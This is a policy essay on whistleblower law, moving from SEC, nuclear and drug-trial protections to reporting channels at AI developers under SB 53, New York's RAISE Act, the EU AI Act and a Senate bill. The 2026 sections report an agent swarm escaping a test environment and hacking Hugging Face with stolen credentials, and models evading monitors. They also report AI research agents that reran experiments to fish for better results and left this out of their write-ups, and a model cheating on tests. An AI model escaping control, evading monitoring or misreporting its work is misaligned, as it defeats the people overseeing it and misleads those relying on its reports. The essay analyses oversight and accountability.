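Companies can also discourage tips without firing anyone. For example, a company might offer a departing accountant six months' pay if she promises not to discuss its affairs with outsiders. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the agency about a possible violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting breaks the rule, and an attempt can be a violation even if the person reports anyway.

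The SEC has applied the rule to fairly subtle wording. Activision Blizzard, a video game company, told departing employees they could report to government agencies, but required them to notify the company if an agency asked them for information. At the broker Guggenheim Securities, the code of conduct allowed staff to report to regulators, while the compliance manual required them to get approval first. The SEC has also acted against companies that made departing employees give up their right to an award.

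Some cases involve conduct instead of documents. In 2022 the SEC charged the co-founder of a technology company for cutting off an employee's access to company systems after the employee complained that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. This kind of retaliation can hurt the regulator as well as the employee, because an employee who loses access to records can no longer find the file that would prove the claim.

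By early 2025 the SEC had listed 34 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting, 12 of them from 2024, but only five over retaliation. One likely reason is that a written agreement is easy to prove, whereas in a retaliation case the SEC has to show why the company punished someone.

The rule's main weakness is that only the SEC can enforce it. An employee who has signed an illegal agreement can send the SEC a copy, but cannot bring a case under the rule. WilmerHale describes a continued decline in SEC enforcement, which may make companies less careful about what they ask employees to sign.

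### Nuclear workers deal with two agencies

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act gives nuclear workers a claim against an employer who retaliates. It protects people who raise safety concerns only with their employer, as Somers did when he lost his Dodd-Frank claim, as well as those who go to the NRC. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate them, pay lost wages and compensate them for other harm.

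The NRC enforces its own ban on retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, by fining the company or acting against its license. If a technician loses her job after reporting a leaking valve and waits eight months to complain, she has probably lost her claim at the Labor Department. The NRC can still investigate and fine the plant, but that won't get her wages back.

A finding of retaliation by the Labor Department or a court can prompt the NRC to act. While the NRC considers enforcement, it may send a letter asking the company what it is doing to reassure other workers. It typically sends a "chilling effect letter" if it concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction. The NRC sent neither kind of letter in 2024, although it confirmed a chilled work environment at Saint Lucie that year.

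Before the NRC investigates a retaliation complaint, the worker has to present facts that support four points:

- The worker raised a safety concern or did something else the law protects.
- The employer took action against the worker.
- The people responsible knew what the worker had done.
- The worker's conduct was at least part of the reason for the employer's action.

Only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors in 2024 passed this test. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had closed about a quarter of those. In 83% of the closed cases, the worker had turned down mediation or an investigation and withdrawn the complaint. The NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concerns from 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take up to a year.

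Mediation also produced few results. The NRC offered it 18 times in 2024, and both sides accepted in eight cases. By mid-April 2025, one of those had settled and two were still open. In the past, about half of mediated cases have settled, so 2024 may have been a poor year.

The NRC does not explain why so many people withdraw. Some may have found other jobs, and others may not have wanted to spend a year giving evidence against their managers. But these figures would not reassure a worker deciding whether to report.

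### Drug trials fall between several laws

The federal drug statute appears to have no general protection for people who report problems with drugs or clinical trials. Congress added one for food workers in 2011. A factory worker who reports contaminated cereal to the FDA therefore has a federal remedy, but a nurse who reports invented blood tests in a drug trial has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

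- Sarbanes-Oxley may help if the nurse's employer is a listed company or a contractor for one. She must reasonably believe that the false data deceived investors or involved another kind of fraud the act covers.
- The False Claims Act protects people who try to stop fraud against the government. A complaint that a clinic is breaking trial rules may not qualify, as Brook Jackson found.
- Another federal law protects employees of organizations that receive federal contracts or grants. It could cover a university researcher on a federally funded trial, but only if she reports to one of the officials or bodies the law lists. A report to the FDA alone might not count if a different agency funds the trial.
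- State laws vary. California protects employees who report violations of federal rules to a government agency, but many states give private employees much less protection.

An employee of a small private company testing its first drug may have the least protection, because the company has no publicly traded shares, the government has not bought the drug, and there may be no federal grant. Yet a tip about false data is most valuable at this early stage. Congress could close the gap fairly simply by extending the protection for food workers to people who work on clinical trials.

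### How often employers retaliate

Nobody knows what share of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, because many never become known. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample. The figure is a range because the accounts left some cases unclear. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who had blown the whistle on Nuclear Energy Services.

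Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the sample. It made little or no difference for 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, for example, received $2.5 million from the settlement of the pollution case that made her famous, and built a career on it.

These percentages come only from famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Retaliation can make a case more newsworthy, so the sample may exaggerate how common it is. The sample could also leave out some of the worst cases, such as an engineer whose employer fired her before she had enough evidence to convince anyone. At least 87% of the sample had some moral motive, and such people may be more willing than their colleagues to report when they expect retaliation.

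The sample is also a poor test of the laws on retaliation. Some cases date from long before Sarbanes-Oxley, 43% involved government bodies, and the most common industry was intelligence.

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in 43–83% of the cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was one in 40–83%. The ranges are too wide to show which mattered more. Even perfect protection against retaliation would not remove that doubt, so many people would still have a reason to keep quiet.

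For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had filed qui tam suits. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety. The interviewees named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive large sums. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the stress came from retaliation and how much from years of litigation, but either could deter colleagues who saw it from reporting.

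*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence about whether the cost of retaliation affects whether people report. State unemployment benefits make losing a job less costly, and when they became more generous, employees made more workplace safety complaints to OSHA.

The study is useful because it covers ordinary complaints, not only famous ones. But unemployment benefits replace a much smaller share of a senior engineer's salary than of a warehouse worker's. An engineer who expects to lose her career for reporting a false safety analysis probably wouldn't decide to report it because of a few hundred dollars a week.

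### Why a legal remedy can come too late

Unemployment benefits can arrive within weeks, while a court award may take years. The delay matters because an employee has to decide whether to report before she knows if her employer will retaliate or if she would win in court.

The hypothetical engineer keeps quiet because a 50% chance of losing $600,000 outweighs the $250,000 that reporting is worth to her. Now suppose a law entitles her to recover the full $600,000, but she thinks she has only a 25% chance of winning. She also values $110 a year from now the same as $100 today.

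| When a court would pay | Value today of a 25% chance of $600,000 | Expected cost of reporting | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal remedy | $0 | $300,000 | No |
| After six years | About $85,000 | About $258,000 | No |
| After one year | About $136,000 | About $232,000 | Yes |

An employee may be willing to report only if she expects compensation for retaliation within a year, even though the law promises her the same amount if it comes later. Doubling the award, as Dodd-Frank does for back pay, could also persuade her to report, but she would still have to pay her rent while she waited.

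An employee can move a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court after 180 days, so a slow agency can't block it indefinitely, but she then has to start again before a judge. Delay also makes reinstatement much less valuable. After six years, her old team may have left and the managers who fired her may still be there.

Even a slow remedy can deter retaliation if managers expect it to be expensive. A company that may have to pay a whistleblower's legal bills as well as its own has some reason not to retaliate. But the manager who harasses her usually doesn't pay those bills, and harassment is harder to prove than a dismissal.

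### What anonymity adds and costs

Anonymity can prevent retaliation, because an employer can't easily punish the sender of a tip without knowing who it is. A lawsuit can only compensate for retaliation afterwards. Only four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked secrets to outside publishers, so their cases don't show how well regulators protect their sources.

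The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most of the smaller companies that use nuclear materials. At such a company, managers could guess who had complained just from learning that someone had.

Anonymity can make a worker's legal position worse if the employer correctly guesses who sent the tip. Under the NRC's test, the people who punished the worker must have known about the concern. A manager can say he didn't know who sent the tip, and the worker then has to show that he did. This is much easier for someone who reported openly in a dated email. Beri and Baker suggest that going public can itself discourage retaliation, because outsiders would notice it.

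The engineer's decision depends on how many other people could have sent the same tip. Suppose anonymity lowers her chance of an award from 10% to 6% because investigators can't question her as easily. If the award would be $2 million and she values a clear conscience at $50,000, reporting is worth $170,000 to her before counting retaliation. If 40 colleagues had access to the same file, the chance of retaliation might fall to 20%, for an expected cost of $120,000, and she would report. If only two others had access, the chance might still be 45% and the expected cost $270,000, so she would keep quiet.

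## Reporting channels and protections at AI developers

An employee in California who finds a false statement in an AI company's safety report can report it to the state attorney general, and the law forbids the company from punishing her for doing so. She can receive an award only if the falsehood also misled investors and the SEC wins a large enough case. If she is worried about a danger but the company has broken no law, her protection depends on her job. If she tells a private evaluator instead of a government, she probably has no protection.

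Most of these rules date from 2025 and 2026. Lawmakers wrote them partly in response to a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned, because he refused to promise never to disparage it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The hypothetical engineer who kept quiet about a misleading submission faced a 50% chance of losing $600,000. Kokotajlo faced a much larger and more certain loss for refusing to make that promise, whether or not he ever reported anything.

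In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that wasn't yet illegal.

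The next month, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Agreements that discourage people from contacting the SEC can violate its Rule 21F-17. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes how the complaint led several senators to question the company. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, the senators asked whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and gave workers a way to report concerns, as it required its suppliers to do.

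Employees had also objected that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a release date in May 2024. Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois, who denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Hurried testing could make a safety report misleading. But the pledge to the White House that OpenAI had allegedly undermined was voluntary, so an employee who reported the rushed testing might not have been reporting a legal violation.

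### What California's law requires and protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has since made some misleading safety statements illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

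A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

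- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from misleading people in any important respect about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it is weaker than the NRC's rule, which also covers omissions and honest mistakes. If an AI company omits a failed test from a report, the attorney general has to show that the omission made the report misleading.

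SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain thefts of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon is almost certainly covered, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and comes across the test results probably isn't.

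A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to stop her from reporting.

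SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts would solve only part of the problem Kokotajlo faced. It stops a company from making a covered employee promise not to contact the attorney general, but it doesn't forbid an agreement not to criticize the company in public.

If an employee sues over retaliation under SB 53, the burden of proof is much the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can ask a judge for a temporary order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her colleagues would be afraid to speak up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The order may be the most useful protection in SB 53 because it could keep her in her job while the case continues.

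### The internal channel and the attorney general

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

Monthly updates are more than SEC whistleblowers get, and more frequent than the NRC's updates on delayed cases. Anonymity may offer little protection, though, if only four people at a company test for biological risks. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to run this channel.

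Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one every year. The statute doesn't require notice to other employees, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes this as notice to all employees. The server engineer, who isn't covered, may therefore never hear that she has rights under other laws.

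California's attorney general can receive reports through an existing whistleblower hotline and pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it harder for a company to find out who sent one. However, SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to look into a tip, doesn't require a reply to the sender and offers no awards.

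Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The maximum fine may embarrass a large company, but it is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a major model a month earlier.

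### Did late amendments weaken it?

The Assembly amended the bill on September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final version, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Winshell argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

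*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the law. Contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most ordinary employees fall outside the definition of a covered employee. Luskin also thinks the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high and will lead to expensive litigation. The law mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but doesn't specify back pay or damages, and it doesn't prohibit agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

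Luskin is right about who the law leaves out, and this is its biggest weakness. Some of the other criticism goes too far. The list of critical safety incidents mainly determines whose job is covered, although Luskin treats it as a threshold that a whistleblower's concern has to meet. Nobody has to wait for an injury before reporting, and the high threshold doesn't apply to an employee who reports a false statement or another violation.

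Defenders of SB 53 can point out that it leaves California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in place for employees whom SB 53's own protections do not cover. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency, and SB 53 confirms that they can use it to report violations of the new AI rules. Because SB 53 bans false statements to the public about catastrophic risk, a server engineer who is not a covered employee can report such a statement as a violation.

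The table shows how the two laws seem to fit together for someone who contacts the attorney general.

| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company made a false statement about catastrophic risk | SB 53 and Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Probably neither |
| A model poses a catastrophic danger, but the company has broken no law | SB 53 | Probably neither | Probably neither |
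| A model poses a smaller danger, and the company has broken no law | Probably neither | Probably neither | Probably neither |

This answer is reasonable for misleading submissions but weak for the dangers that "Right to Warn" describes. Luskin adds that California courts also let employees sue if a dismissal violates public policy, which may help some of the people in the last two rows.

A California Assembly committee analysis lists labor groups, AI safety groups and the AI developer Anthropic as supporters of the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents.

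### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it allows the attorney general to sue over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, but New York may need one less than other states do. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, and that New York is an exception. Its general law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. The server engineer would therefore be better protected in New York if she wanted to report a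 dangerous model that broke no rule.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through the same system. The EU's whistleblower directive didn't cover reports about violations of the AI Act until August 2, 2026. Before then, the directive protected people who used the tool only if the violation also fell under another law it covered, such as the rules on product safety.

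The directive now protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Fines can also be much larger than California's. A company that gives the European Commission misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, and the office can act on it if her company sells its models in Europe. But if she were fired for it, a European court probably could not get her job back. Most leading American developers have their research staff in the United States, so the EU may find it easier to use tips from these employees than to protect them from retaliation.

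### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would remove many of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labor.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, or an "AI violation". The bill defines a violation as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

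S. 1792 sets no minimum number of deaths. If managers ignore evidence that a model could help a criminal shut down one hospital, an employee could probably report it under S. 1792. To report it under SB 53, the employee would have to connect the danger to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or identify a violation of SB 53.

But the bill has a gap for employees who report that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk. Such deception breaks California law, while the bill's definition refers to federal law. The employee would have to show that she reasonably believed the company had also broken a federal rule or was failing to deal with a danger. In many cases she could, because companies that hide a bad test result have usually not fixed the problem either.

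The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with the power to act. Its protection for internal reports improves on Dodd-Frank.

The bill's remedies combine parts of the two financial laws. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if it made no final decision within 180 days. As under Dodd-Frank, she could recover double back pay and would generally have up to six years to sue. She would also be entitled to get her old job back and to recover her legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force her into arbitration. The bill doesn't offer whistleblowers financial awards.

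The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups have endorsed the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley argues in the same document that severance and nondisclosure agreements have discouraged AI workers from talking to the government, including Congress.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered language nearly identical to Grassley's 2025 bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the 2025 bill already included them. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

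### The dismissals of October 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by AI companies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of the four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Companies may well honor them, but an employee who loses her job can't sue under them.

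Two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three had broken company policies and violated the trust their work required (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

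Korbak had served as a point of contact for METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had done so. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he received no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

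OpenAI disputes their account. On October 9 it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not describe what the three had shared.

More details came out later in the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected someone had leaked model designs to an outside expert. Police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's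 confidential information outside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule about sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Judging the accounts requires knowing what the three shared and whether their jobs allowed it, and OpenAI has not published evidence on either point. The use of disappearing messages would worry a security team, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because people also use them for ordinary private conversations. If the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to clear themselves either.

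An earlier dismissal at OpenAI that year was also disputed. In January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees decide for themselves why it happened.

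The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree about safety. In the nuclear industry, a regulator could check for this effect by interviewing staff, as the NRC did at Saint Lucie. No US agency has a comparable program for AI developers.

### Does any law protect talking to an evaluator?

Whistleblower laws probably don't directly protect employees of AI developers who report concerns to private evaluators. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee can report, and the list doesn't include private evaluators. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects reports to government bodies and to people with authority inside the company. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank don't cover reports to evaluators either, and S. 1792 wouldn't if it passed. The EU directive protects some disclosures to the public,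 but generally only if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger.

An employee who is fired after talking to an evaluator can argue that she had permission if doing so was her job. That might show that the company's stated reason for firing her is false, but it does not make the conversation a protected report. Most American employers can fire people for any legal reason, even a bad one, or for no reason.

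A researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator has a better case if she also raised it with someone on SB 53's list of recipients. Suppose she tells her manager, and then an evaluator, that a model is evading its monitors. If she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic, SB 53 protects what she told her manager. If that disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her solely for telling the evaluator. A company with a clear rule about outside communication, and a record of enforcing it, might well succeed.

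A researcher who wants legal protection should therefore send the information to the attorney general, preferably before she speaks to anyone outside the company, though an evaluator such as METR is far more likely to understand the technical problem. Under the White House accord, evaluators are supposed to check the companies' claims, but they depend partly on company staff who can lose their jobs for telling them too much.

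Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by expanding the list of protected recipients to include evaluators whom the company has hired or given access. Companies would reasonably want limits on what staff could share, since model designs are valuable secrets. But a company that has already agreed to let an evaluator see its work has less to lose from an employee's candid answer to that evaluator than from a leak to a newspaper.

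### Congress and California respond

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI on October 29 to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, including questions about what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and requested answers by November 13. Constantin reports that they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

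Their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

If the account is accurate, the two employees reported the weakness, but the people they told did not fix it. SB 53 was already in force, so depending on their jobs, the employees may have been able to take the same warning to the attorney general with legal protection.

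California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. According to the complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still matter to the case because breaking another statute can count as unfair competition.

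Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An employee who knew which test logs existed could help him ask for the right ones. Starting January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymized information each year about the reports his office has reviewed from covered employees. Until then, the public has no official count of how many people have used the law.

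## Could tips reveal flawed AI safety research?

Suppose an AI company tests whether a new model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. Under the company's published safety framework, the model passes if it tries in fewer than 1% of runs. The company reports three attempts in 600 runs, or 0.5%, and releases the model. A researcher on the team knows that the team did 1,000 runs. The 400 unreported runs contained 17 attempts, so the full result is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the model failed.

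If she writes to California's attorney general that "the safety testing was dishonest", his staff will have very little to check. A useful tip would contain:

- the sentence in the risk report that she thinks is misleading, and the 1% limit from the framework;
- the name of the test, the dates of the runs and the exact checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model that the team tested;
- the number of runs the team made and the number the company reported;
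- where the company keeps the records, and who decided to leave out the 400 runs;
- the reason they gave, and whether the company had a rule for excluding runs before anyone saw the results.

The last item matters because dropping runs can be good practice. If the monitoring software crashed during those 400 runs, they are poor evidence about the model. Excluding crashed runs is careful practice when the team decides to do it in advance, but probably not when it starts looking for crashes after 17 bad results.

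### Checking the missing runs

The easiest check is to count the runs. The attorney general could demand a list of every run of that test on that checkpoint between two dates. Even if someone had deleted the transcripts, the company's records of computing use would probably show about 1,000 runs. Nobody would need to judge whether the test was any good, just as the SEC could have exposed Madoff simply by asking the clearing house about his account.

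If the transcripts survive, a specialist can read the dropped runs and find out whether they were faulty. Transcripts can also show that a model passed a test without solving the task itself. Testers at NIST, the US government's standards agency, read transcripts of OpenAI's o3 model attempting software repairs and found cases where it had looked up the published fix online, which the score alone would not have revealed.

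An investigator could also repeat the test. If the true rate is 2%, 400 new runs should produce about eight attempts, with only about a 4% chance of three or fewer. If the true rate is 0.5%, they should produce about two. But a rerun needs the same checkpoint and settings, which the company controls. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o1 model got widely varying results in programming tests depending on the software framework around it, so a company could blame an unfavorable rerun on a change in the setup. A rerun also can't show whether anyone hid the first result on purpose.

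California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, but his office does not specialize in testing models. NIST has staff who can test them, but SB 53 gives NIST no power to demand a company's records. The attorney general would probably do best to hire specialists and use the tip to decide which records to obtain himself.

### Four flaws in the same test

The company's figure of 0.5% could be wrong for several reasons, and a tip would not help with all of them.

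| Flaw | What happened | Who knows | Can a tip reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing misstatement | A manager writes that the team made only 600 runs | The manager and the team | Yes |
| Selective reporting | The company describes 600 runs accurately and omits the other 400 | The team | Usually, but the company may have an excuse |
| Unnoticed honest error | A scoring program records most of the attempts as safe behavior | Nobody | No |
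| AI-generated research that no person fully understood | An AI agent runs the test, drops 400 runs and writes the summary | Possibly nobody | Only the lack of human checking |

Tips work best against knowing misstatements, because somebody has to know the truth. Here the number of runs would nearly prove the case. A manager who knew about all 1,000 runs could hardly rely on SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements.

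A company accused of selective reporting can answer that the 400 runs were faulty, and there may be no settled rule for judging that claim. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) was open about this and did not consider any of its numbers a robust measurement. A less scrupulous tester could report only the most flattering result and defend the method behind it as one of several reasonable ones. The researcher's tip is much stronger if she has a message showing that her team chose its method after seeing the results.

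A tip can't reveal a scoring error that no one has noticed, but an outsider who reads the transcripts or repeats the test might find it.

AI agents already produce research with the fourth kind of flaw. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training method. Each model had the equivalent of 3,000 hours on one AI chip. The better model achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

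Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Epoch's staff had to check the work behind the write-ups to find out which gains were real.

A manager who read only those write-ups could have passed on a misleading result in good faith. An employee might still have something to report if the company claims that its researchers reviewed the test and she knows that nobody opened the transcripts. That claim would be false, and access records could confirm it. Without such a claim, she may have no false statement to report. Lawmakers could help by requiring developers to state which parts of a risk assessment a person checked, and how.

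### How AI research differs from drugs, reactors and accounts

AI developers control their own evidence, as drug companies, nuclear operators and listed companies do. The 400 missing runs resemble a failed drug trial that a company leaves out of its application. An investigator could compare the log of runs with what the company filed, as with the laboratory notebooks at Ranbaxy or the operators' logs at Millstone.

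The comparison with Ranbaxy is weaker when a regulator has to judge the research itself. Inspectors knew which stability tests the company should have run, but AI developers largely design their own safety tests. Even published tests are often poor. According to The Decoder, a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, or standard tests, found that nearly all had weaknesses in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistics.

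Experts also disagree about what good safety research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written, then estimated how often different researchers would prefer the same proposal. The estimate was 53% before any discussion, and 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the study had dropped judgments the researchers weren't confident about.

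The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Estimated agreement on those pairs is 77%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

Finished research may be easier to judge than a proposal because there are results to examine. But the 77% comes from pairs selected for clear differences, and the disputes that reach a regulator will often be harder to judge. Whether the company left out 400 runs is a question of fact, but a tip that a test was badly designed could easily start an argument between experts that nobody can settle.

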